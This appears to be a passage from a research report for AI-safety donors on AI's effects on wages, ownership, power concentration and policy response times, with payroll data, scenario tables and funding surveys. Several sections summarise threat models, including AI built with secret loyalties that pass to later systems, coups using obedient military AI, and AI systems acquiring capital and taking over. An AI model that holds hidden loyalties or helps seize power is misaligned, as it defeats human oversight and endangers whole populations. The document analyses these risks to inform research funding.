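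Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil draw an optimistic conclusion from this kind of arithmetic. They expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, thanks to investments, property and public payments. If US output rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. (They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.)

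Barnett and colleagues' reassurance depends heavily on the condition about tax revenue. The US government now raises most of its money from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so revenue could keep pace only if Congress taxed capital much more heavily. They also consider the risk to people without capital quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out most of the world.

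Barnett and colleagues' main comparison is with Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but only citizens qualify for most benefits, which include a pension of at least $5,700 a month and retirement from age 50. They expect people to live like Qatar's citizens, with AI in place of the migrants. Qatar shows that a population can live very well on work done by others, but it is a monarchy whose citizens have little say in how it is run, so it is a better example of high income than of political power.

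Kulveit and colleagues don't regard redistribution as a complete solution. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. If it instead collects money from AI companies and pays it out to citizens, they need the government more than it needs them. A basic income could therefore give people enough money while weakening their influence over the government. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they depend on state pensions and still have plenty of political influence, but they have it because politicians need their votes.

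The economic part of this step is well supported if full automation happens. The claim that governments would stop serving people they no longer need is much less certain, and it depends on whether elections still decide who governs.

### How owners could gain control

Anyone who wants to rule without popular consent needs other people's help, or a replacement for it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders of projects this large have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but they wouldn't have to convince an AI workforce in the same way.

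Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich have much political power. They cite research showing that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and argue that wealthy people would have abolished redistribution long ago if they could coordinate to do it. This is a fair point about wealthy people today, who still rely on human officials, police officers and employees, but it is weaker evidence about owners who could automate all of these jobs.

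Seizing power also doesn't require great wealth. Hadshar describes three ways to stage a military coup with AI. A head of state could have military systems trained to obey him rather than the law. A company could build secret loyalties into its AI, which might pass them on to later systems until an army deployed one. Attackers with a large advantage in hacking could disable a country's military AI or take it over. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because the rest of the army stayed out.

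Mature democracies have had almost no coups, and a group that took over one country would still have to deal with the others. But the basic mechanism is plausible, because automating an army removes the soldiers who might refuse an order. This mechanism has very little to do with wages, so even a perfect forecast of the labor share would do almost nothing to help prevent a coup.

Economists could contribute more on another of Hadshar's routes, in which one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. No country now produces more than about a quarter of world output, and no company produces even 1%. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the total after about 24 years, or in less than nine years if it grew by 100% a year.

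The slower case is hard to believe, because the country would have to stop its technology from spreading for more than two decades. The faster case deserves more attention, and it also points to a gap in the donors' growth research, since a forecast for the world economy doesn't show whether growth is shared or limited to a single country.

### Whether people could undo it

In the past, oppressed people could strike or revolt, rulers died, and foreign rivals sometimes overthrew dictators. Hadshar thinks advanced AI could remove all these limits on dictatorship. Strikes would not work if nobody needed the strikers' labor, and an AI government could keep a dead ruler's values in force. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

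Drago and Laine raise a related problem with countries like Oman. A ruler who pays for welfare because he fears a revolt can stop paying when the fear goes away, and surveillance and cheap drones might make a successful revolt impossible.

In 2025, Scott Alexander replied to Laine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with several reasons why inequality might not last. Rich people could divide their fortunes among huge numbers of children, or settlers on other planets could start again with different rules. He found it "pretty likely" that several AI companies would hold each other in check, so that none could overthrow the government, and that voters would tax wealth heavily enough to reduce inequality. He thought voters might support such taxes because they would be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed billionaires than they are of today's rich.

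People might also slow AI down when they see their influence disappearing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, so the pressure to continue will grow as people become less able to resist it.

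The claim of permanence is the least supported step in the argument, because nobody has observed a state that didn't need people. But the argument doesn't require certainty about permanence. The case for dealing with gradual harm later fails if that harm could include losing control of the government.

### Income, ownership and political control

These arguments share a conclusion about power but differ on how people would lose it, so they call for different research.

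| Argument | Main subject | Who gains power | Most useful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine's essay | Ownership | People who already have capital | How fortunes grow, and whether newcomers can still make one |
| Drago and Laine | Income and ownership | Governments and AI companies | Taxes, ownership and public finance after full automation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Political control, partly through income | Perhaps no human at all | Measures of human influence, including AI's share of output |
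| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Political control | A small group of officials or executives | Tests for secret loyalties, and rules for military AI |

Distributional economics is central to the first two rows, useful for the third and marginal for the fourth. A safety donor could fully accept the case for preventing coups without funding any studies of wages or wealth.

Some research on ownership could still change decisions safety donors already face. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine criticized many people who work on other AI risks for wanting to centralize the technology, for example by tracking chips or requiring permits to train models. Such rules may keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but AI is also a means of production, so limiting who can build it limits who can earn money and hold power with it. Drago and Laine would rather strengthen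 the world's defenses against AI attacks and then spread the technology widely.

Hadshar also gives reasons why concentration could lower other risks. A single developer would have no competitors and so less reason to cut corners on safety, and if only one organization had dangerous AI, others would find it harder to build biological weapons. But the fight to become that single developer could itself be dangerous, so she isn't sure whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks on balance.

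This is a stronger reason for a safety donor to study ownership than a general concern about inequality. Suppose a licensing rule lowers the risk of a man-made epidemic but leaves two companies in control of the best AI. To decide whether to support the rule, a donor needs some idea of how dangerous that control would be, which a takeoff forecast alone won't provide.

### Five ways to share the capital

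Research on ownership can produce work like Trammell and Ho's June 2026 article, which sorts proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control people would have over the capital that produces their income.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Indirect, by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
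| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government owns | The government votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment or buildings | They can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it |

A government that relies on taxes loses revenue if companies move abroad, but shareholders keep their dividends and votes wherever a company goes. The kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Workers can now stop production by staying home, and after full automation the owners of small pieces of the capital stock could stop it by switching off their machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

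The ranking is approximate, because a democratically controlled fund that used its votes aggressively could influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each.

They also ask why the government shouldn't just give people cash and let them buy shares if they want control. They give three possible reasons. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widely spread ownership could protect everyone, including people who would have sold their shares, from a few very powerful owners, so each person has too little reason to pay for it. And a large fund could invest more cheaply than individuals, or invest in private companies that are closed to them.

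The article includes no estimates, and Trammell and Ho set aside how much money the government would need and how it would raise it, which is probably the harder half of the problem. But the classification is relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' objection to a basic income. If the danger is that people come to depend on the government, giving them shares is a better answer than giving them cash, even when both provide the same income. A forecaster who studied only wages would miss this difference.

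### If people don't control the AI

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe consider all of this secondary, because if AI systems take over by force, it won't matter which humans owned them. The first reason on Alexander's list was that AI might kill everyone, and he was surprised by how few people saw this as a bigger problem than inequality.

If ownership matters only when AI causes no existential catastrophe, this objection reduces the value of work on ownership by roughly the probability of such a catastrophe. Judges in Open Philanthropy's essay contest gave estimates from 5% to 50%, so the work would lose between a twentieth and half of its value, which wouldn't justify ignoring the subject.

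Other critics think human owners could lose everything even without a violent takeover. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that they had quietly assumed people would remain the main owners of capital. If AI systems could own property, he argued, those that invested best would end up with nearly all of it. He also doubted that anyone would keep respecting human property claims, and quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

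*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from history. The feudal aristocracy owned the land at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but that did not keep it in charge. Beren expects competition to also disempower people who live like landlords off an AI economy they own but contribute nothing to, even if they start with all the capital and nobody takes it by force.

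The comparison is useful but less bleak than it sounds, because many aristocratic families stayed comfortable as they lost political power over generations, which is relative disempowerment at worst. They were also competing with other people, who had their own reasons to keep property laws in place.

Both objections weaken the case for studying how people would divide wealth among themselves, but they strengthen the case for studying ownership more broadly, including whether AI systems may hold property, hire people or fund political campaigns. Lawmakers can still decide those questions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labor and capital, which would at least show whether people were losing control of the economy. AI's share would be hard to define, because all the income AI generates today legally belongs to somebody.

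### How bad it would be

Whether Karnofsky was right to consider this harm less extreme depends on what concentrated ownership would lead to.

In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander joked in January 2026 that even the losers would do well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so if he came to own galaxies, the worst case for everyone else might be owning a moon in one of them. If concentrated ownership of AI led only to inequality, Alexander was probably right. He also thinks a takeover by oligarchs is unlikely, a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty. Mowshowitz would happily accept others owning galaxies, provided that he was rich, his family didn't age and the political system was stable.

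That condition matters most because an owner this wealthy could redistribute cheaply but wouldn't have to. The joke about the moon relies on the owner's generosity, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to depend on philanthropy.

If concentrated ownership led to unaccountable rule, the harm could be as extreme as anything on Karnofsky's list. Hadshar's example is the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. As an invented illustration, if there were a 5% chance that a small group takes lasting control of the world, and a 10% chance that such a group then kills the same share of the world's people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths, equal to that of a 1 in 800 chance of human extinction. Cutting that risk by a tenth would save a million lives in expectation, slightly more than lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage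 points.

Hadshar also gives two reasons to expect less cruelty. Dictators often repress people because they fear losing power, so a completely secure ruler would have less need to. The people who won power might also be unusually well-meaning. She finds neither reason very convincing, since people willing to seize power are often willing to abuse it.

Kulveit and colleagues would count the permanent loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody's standard of living fell. A longtermist donor has a strong reason to agree, because a lasting mistake about who holds power would affect every later generation. A donor who counts only deaths and lost income would see much less harm in a rich, peaceful world that ordinary people could no longer influence.

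80,000 Hours, whose perspective is close to the donors', lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the AI-driven version and one public grant program, worth $4 million. She still advised most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because publicizing ways to seize power could inspire someone to try, and stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by officials easier. Those warnings apply much less to research on taxes, public funds and share ownership, which would be of little use to someone trying to seize power.

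## Will harm to workers arrive slowly enough to be dealt with later?

Karnofsky gave job losses a lower priority in 2016 partly because he expected the harm to develop gradually, and so far he has mostly been right. Firms have hired fewer young people for some kinds of office work, but employment as a whole has held up. The harm could come faster in the next few years if firms adopt AI quickly.

### Fast takeoff and slow harm

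The growth models describe rapid automation, so a donor who accepts Davidson's three-year takeoff can expect harm to workers to arrive slowly only if firms are slow to adopt AI. Donors who think such a fast takeoff is unlikely still have reason to consider its effects on workers, because safety donors already plan for unlikely futures. If a 10% chance of explosive growth is part of the reason to fund AI safety, it is also a reason to ask what would happen to workers if that growth happened. Slow AI progress would leave time to deal with both catastrophe and unemployment, but if progress is fast, both could arrive early, and a donor who left one for later would probably run out of time.

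*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts expert opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. The patient expect it to displace and assist workers over several decades. The excited expect it to create more work for people than it removes. The camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how many new jobs will follow.

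Karnofsky's expectation fits with the patient camp, which argues that AI can't yet do long, complex tasks, that it is too unreliable to leave unchecked, and that companies are slow to reorganize. The claim about capability is now the weakest. Tawil cites a test on freelance projects that take people several days, in which the best system in March 2026 matched professional work about 4% of the time, but models have improved a great deal since. The other two claims are stronger. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, somebody may still have to check everything it does, and factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electric power.

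A donor who forecasts a short takeoff has already rejected the claim about capability, so for that donor the case for slow harm depends only on reliability and adoption. Tawil also points out that each camp could be right in turn. Adoption might be slow for years until a breakthrough removes the obstacles, and job losses could then come abruptly. Dewey had raised this possibility in 2017. If this happens, reassuring data from the slow years would be a poor guide to the later ones.

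### Young workers since 2022

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could take over their tasks.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

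This gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing young employees. Base pay has changed little. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task outright, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant.

A 19% gap is serious for the people affected but very hard to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations, so the gap amounts to about 1% of all the jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked.

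Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused young workers in exposed occupations to fall behind. For young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged the least exposed fifth by 18 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 9 points after the researchers allowed for how many people in each occupation had been to college. Education could be a rival explanation, or AI could be harming college-educated occupations in particular, since models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved apart before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now cite them among the researchers who found the divergence before ChatGPT.

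The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The pattern is probably real, and AI is a plausible cause, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19% it explains.

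French data look similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations that AI can easily perform or assist. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

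Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily was not significantly different from employment elsewhere. The employment comparison could miss job losses, however, because heavy users may have been growing faster to begin with, and if they win customers from rivals, the lost jobs will be at the rivals. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because so little time has passed.

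Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Canada is the main counterexample. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a Head Topics report on the study. This comparison is important because a general slump in hiring can look like an effect of AI when only exposed jobs are examined.

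But the Bank of Canada found signs that jobs in the most exposed occupations have become harder to get than in 2019. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, while the two groups lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate. The two findings are compatible if a weak economy hurt all young applicants and AI made jobs in some occupations even harder to get. An earlier Statistics Canada study reported that about 6% of businesses using AI had cut employment because of it, a share that stayed steady over two survey periods. That figure excludes jobs lost at competitors and people firms would otherwise have hired.

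Tasks can move to AI before jobs disappear. In August 2026, Epoch surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the US about work they now give to AI instead of to other people. A survey like this can detect the change early, but a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Because it includes only employed adults, the survey also misses the people in the payroll studies who never got a job.

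All of this fits slow harm, but a government that plans to respond later could miss the damage for years if it relies on layoffs and benefit claims as warning signs. When firms shrink by not hiring, there are no mass layoffs to report, and a graduate with no work history usually can't claim unemployment benefits in the US.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The payroll data end in June 2026, so they can't show how fast harm will come after that. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, works out how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by the start of 2030, but attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.)

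The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers have management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62% of the workforce. The rest, such as builders and electricians, have jobs that AI doesn't directly affect. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, often in the second group, which takes time.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
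|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage of cognitive workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage of all other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

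Even in the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 15 points, yet total wages are about the same as they would have been without AI, because output is a third larger. Builders and electricians gain roughly what office workers lose, and owners of capital receive all of the extra output.

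Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Each one combines the share of tasks within AI's reach with how often people actually use AI for those tasks. In mid-2026 the first figure is about 14% and the second about 10%, so AI affects some 1.4% of the work in the economy. Both then follow S-shaped curves, and the formula for those curves gives roughly these shares of all work:

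| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 4% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7% | 30% |

At the start of 2028, a government would be trying to tell 2% from 4% or 7%, using surveys that measure AI use badly. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed two years later. In all three scenarios, harm is slow up to now, so the payroll studies can't rule out any of them.

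The harm could also appear mainly in pay or mainly in unemployment, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main version of the extreme scenario, half of the gap between cognitive workers' actual pay and the level at which everyone could find work closes each year. If pay adjusted immediately, it would fall to 42% below the no-AI level, but unemployment among these workers would be only 2.6%. If pay hardly adjusted, it would be 3% above the no-AI level, but unemployment would reach 24%. An agency that tracked only pay or only unemployment could therefore miss serious harm.

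Average wages depend heavily on how quickly the economy can build more capital. In the extreme scenario, they range from 9% below the no-AI level, if capital is slow to expand, to 30% above it. Korinek and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI replaces people widely but isn't much better at the work. In that case, output rises by 7%, total wages fall, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

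About 22% of cognitive work is within AI's reach in the mid-2026 data, rising to about 80% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Davidson uses a different measure, but his median takeoff of three years would reach 100% in 2029 if it started from 20% in 2026. A safety donor who accepts that median should therefore treat something like the extreme scenario as an ordinary possibility, with slow adoption as the main reason to hope for less disruption.

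Three of the model's simplifications make its scenarios look milder. It leaves out robots, so physical work stays safe from automation, and it leaves out the fall in spending that mass unemployment could cause. It also assumes that a displaced office worker who finds a job as an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. But the extreme scenario may be too harsh in another respect, because it assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. That would be unusual, since new tasks replaced about half of the automated ones between 1987 and 2017.

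### Smaller wage gaps, larger fortunes

In two other models, AI hurts the highest-paid workers first, not the lowest-paid as many people expect. A government that relies on wage inequality to detect harm to workers could therefore miss it.

In the UK, about 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution have jobs with high exposure to AI, compared with 15% near the bottom. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), builds these figures into a model of British households. In the model, AI lowers high earners' wages by taking over some of their tasks and raises low earners' wages by making the economy more productive. Wage inequality falls by 1.7 points on the 100-point Gini scale. But high earners also own most of the capital, and AI raises the return on it, so wealth inequality rises by 7.2 points.

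If AI also makes high earners more productive at their remaining tasks, wage inequality falls less or not at all, but wealth inequality still rises. The prediction about wealth is therefore more robust than the one about wages.

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026), Althoff and Reichardt, economists at Stanford and the Barcelona research center CREI, found an equalizing effect for a different reason. AI can make tasks easier, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. With moderate AI progress, the ratio of a wage near the top to one near the bottom falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. Knowledge of law, political science and philosophy loses value, while knowledge of engineering gains value.

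Those figures assume that every worker adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still fell by 15%, but the gain in average wages dropped from 28% to 0.3%. This is a problem for anyone counting on slow adoption to protect workers, because slow adoption delays the harm but may also delay most of the benefit.

Both models describe an economy where people still have plenty of tasks to do, so they can't show what would happen near full automation. For the next several years, though, they give more reason to expect an early warning from lawyers and managers. If these groups are among the first to lose income, they will complain effectively, because they vote, give money to politicians and know how to reach journalists. Recent graduates who can't find a first job have much less influence, and so far they have lost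 the most. The growth of large fortunes may cause no alarm while most wages are rising.

### How long a response takes

Governments can send people money very quickly. They take much longer to change who pays for it.

| Measure | Beginning | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic payments | Law in March 2020 | First payments in April 2020 | About 2 weeks |
| Higher sales tax (VAT) in the UK | Announcement in June 2010 | New rate in January 2011 | About 6 months |
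| Global minimum tax on large companies | Agreement among more than 130 countries in October 2021 | First countries apply it around the start of 2024 | Over 2 years |
| US Social Security pensions | Law in August 1935 | First monthly pensions in January 1940 | Over 4 years |
| Japan's national consumption tax | First government proposal in 1979 | Tax begins in April 1989 | 10 years |
| Universal Credit, the UK's merged welfare payment | Announcement in 2010 | Officials still moving people onto it in 2025 | 15 years |

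The quick measures used existing systems. The US Treasury had tax records for most households in 2020, and British shops were already collecting VAT. The slow measures needed a new tax, a new benefit or new agreement about who should pay.

Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood divide the tax problem into two stages. In the first, AI displaces so much human work that labor taxes can no longer fund the government, and consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. In the second, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it themselves, so taxes on human consumption no longer raise enough either. The government then has to tax the AI systems or the capital behind them.

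European countries could handle much of the first stage by raising VAT. The US has no national VAT, so it would have to create one, as Japan did over ten years. The second stage is harder for everyone, because no country has a tax designed for it and capital can move abroad. In Rockall and colleagues' model, a 15% tax on capital lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth by 3.7 points but also cuts output by 27% and average wages by 12%, because firms adopt much less AI. Losses that large from a moderate tax seem too high to take at face value, but they are still a reason to study how to design such a tax before anyone needs it.

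Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the first stage has barely begun by 2030. Total wages are as high as they would have been without AI, so taxes on them would still raise money, though that revenue would be a shrinking share of a growing economy. The urgent problem would be compensating the people who had lost out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take annual transfers of about 9% of output, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

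A government could borrow that money while it argued about taxes. If output grew by 15% a year and the government paid 8% interest, four years of such transfers would add only about a third of a year's output to its debt. This is probably the best reply to the claim that a late response would fail, but borrowing works only if lenders believe the government will eventually be able to tax the owners of AI. Those owners become richer as the delay goes on, which may make them harder to tax.

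Money wouldn't restore careers, and retraining has a mixed record. Tawil reports that the benefits of a major US program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses seem to raise wages more than other courses, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. He recommends small trials of wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A trial that follows people for two or three years has to start well before the government needs the result.

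The 2016 argument holds up fairly well for emergency payments but poorly for new taxes. If lawmakers waited until the scenarios diverged around the start of 2028 and then took four years to enact a tax reform, it would take effect in 2032, two years after cognitive unemployment reached 18% in the extreme scenario. In the modest scenario, waiting would do almost no harm.

### Signs that harm is speeding up

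The expectation that harm will arrive slowly can be tested, because most of the evidence that would contradict it can be measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their payroll results every month. The warning levels below are judgments based on those results and on the substantial scenario.

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap in exposed jobs | 19% at ages 22–25, nothing comparable for experienced workers | A lasting gap among workers over 30 |
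| People leaving or losing exposed jobs | Rates are falling, as in other jobs | Rates rise in exposed jobs but not in others |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | About 3% | Above 4.5% before 2030, without a similar rise among other workers |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Little change | Pay falls behind pay for physical work for several years |
| Labor share | About 60% | A fall of more than one point a year |
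| Share of all work that AI affects | About 1.4% | More than 4% by the start of 2028 |

Comparing workers exposed to AI with others is essential, because an ordinary recession would also raise unemployment and cut hiring. The age of the people affected may be the most useful early sign. A weak sign has already appeared among workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged that in the least exposed fifth by 5 to 7 points, depending on the sample, though the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

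A donor could decide in advance what levels of economic indicators would justify paying for research on taxes and wages, much as AI companies promise safeguards if their models pass certain tests. These levels would have to be low because designing and testing a new tax could easily take more than two years. If a donor waited for high unemployment among office workers, governments would have improvised their own policies before the research was finished.

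## Who else pays for research on AI, wages and ownership

Safety donors don't have to pay for research on taxes and wages if somebody else will. Karnofsky used a version of this argument in 2016, when he called job losses somewhat less neglected than AI misuse or accidents. It is now a strong argument against funding more studies of how today's AI affects jobs. There is much less research on who would earn and own what under full or nearly full automation, and most of the new money for it comes from AI companies, whose profits are part of what it studies.

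### Money for research on today's jobs

In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) awarded over $3 million to 19 studies through its AI at Work program. Most are experiments in real workplaces. One tests custom AI tools at large East African banks. Another uses bank and credit card data to study how Uber and Lyft drivers respond to competition from self-driving taxis. Schmidt Sciences chose worker displacement and scientists' productivity as the priorities for its next round.

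Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists eight academics who each receive $100,000, computing resources and early access to new models. Their subjects include small businesses, inequality and how workers delegate tasks to AI. Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* names 23 researchers in the latest group of fellows at the company's AI Economy Institute. Most of their 15 projects concern how AI spreads and how it changes firms, though one is about how spreadsheets affected auditors' wages.

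Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, have pledged $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. The money is for labor, the arts, democracy, education and security, so an even split would give labor about $20 million a year. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call in September for projects in which workers, artists, students and others decide how their communities use and govern AI. Such projects may give workers more say over AI but are unlikely to produce models of wages.

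Public research councils seem to play a smaller part. In a recent working paper, economist and AI book author Joshua Gans and his co-authors thanked Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council for funding. In the US, federally funded research fell from 1.86% of output in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, according to Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research*. These figures cover every field, so they're only weak evidence about economics.

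Some researchers are on several of these lists. Brian Jabarian of Carnegie Mellon has support from Schmidt Sciences, Google and Microsoft, and two other economists each have support from two of the three. A new donor would partly be competing for researchers who already have funding. But Schmidt Sciences had more than 300 applicants for its 19 awards, so some good projects may still be unfunded.

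### The pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI

The sums grew enormously in 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had offered economists quick grants of up to $50,000. In June it pledged an initial $200 million, and it now plans to give most projects $5–30 million and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five priorities:

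- how firms bring AI into the workplace, and whether workers have a say in it
- retraining, job placement and other help for people changing jobs
- income support for people whose jobs don't come back
- giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth before any disruption
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs and better public services

Anthropic wants large experiments and pilots, such as a "fire drill" in which a US state would rapidly expand a few retraining programs to see how well they would work during mass job losses.

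The fourth priority is ownership. Anthropic would pay for trials of accounts that give people capital in advance instead of cash after they lose their jobs. It would also fund pilots in which data centers pay a regular return to local residents, and comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains and computing.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to work on AI's economic effects. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, divided the work into measuring those effects, supporting workers through the transition, and building long-term economic security. They conceded that the transition measures aren't designed for a world where much less income comes from wages. The long-term work is meant for that world and includes public wealth funds and a shift of taxes from labor to capital.

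Neither funder has said how it will divide its money. If each split it evenly among its priorities, the two programs that deal most directly with ownership would receive $40 million from Anthropic and $83 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Together, that is nearly twice the $68.2 million that Coefficient Giving gave to Epoch and Neil Thompson's lab at MIT over several years. Hardly any of the money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation has produced research yet.

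Politicians have also become interested in these questions, which a donor in 2016 might not have expected. As of June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). President Trump said he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public.

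### How much of the research is about full automation

In December 2025, Patel shared his essay with Trammell on inequality after full automation and wrote that "it's weird how little thought has gone into what to do about it". He was promoting his own work, so the remark is not a neutral survey of the field. The contents of the leading book on the subject are better evidence of how much thought the question has received.

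*The Economics of Transformative AI* collects sixteen studies for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of US academic economists. Its editors asked contributors to assume that AI already matches the world's brightest people and works many times faster, and to work out what would follow for their own subjects. If research on income and ownership after full automation were common, it should be easy to find in this volume.

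| Main subject | Chapters | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Markets, firms and information | 6 | Competition among AI providers, trade between AI agents (two chapters), how companies reorganize, central planning, the supply of reliable information |
| Innovation, science and measurement | 4 | The value of machine "geniuses", bottlenecks in research, gaps in output statistics, algorithms in science |
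| Work, purpose and personal decisions | 3 | Which US workers could adapt to losing their jobs, purpose without work, AI that helps people choose |
| Income and taxes when AI does most of the work | 2 | Restrepo's chapter on wages, and Korinek and Lockwood's on public finance |
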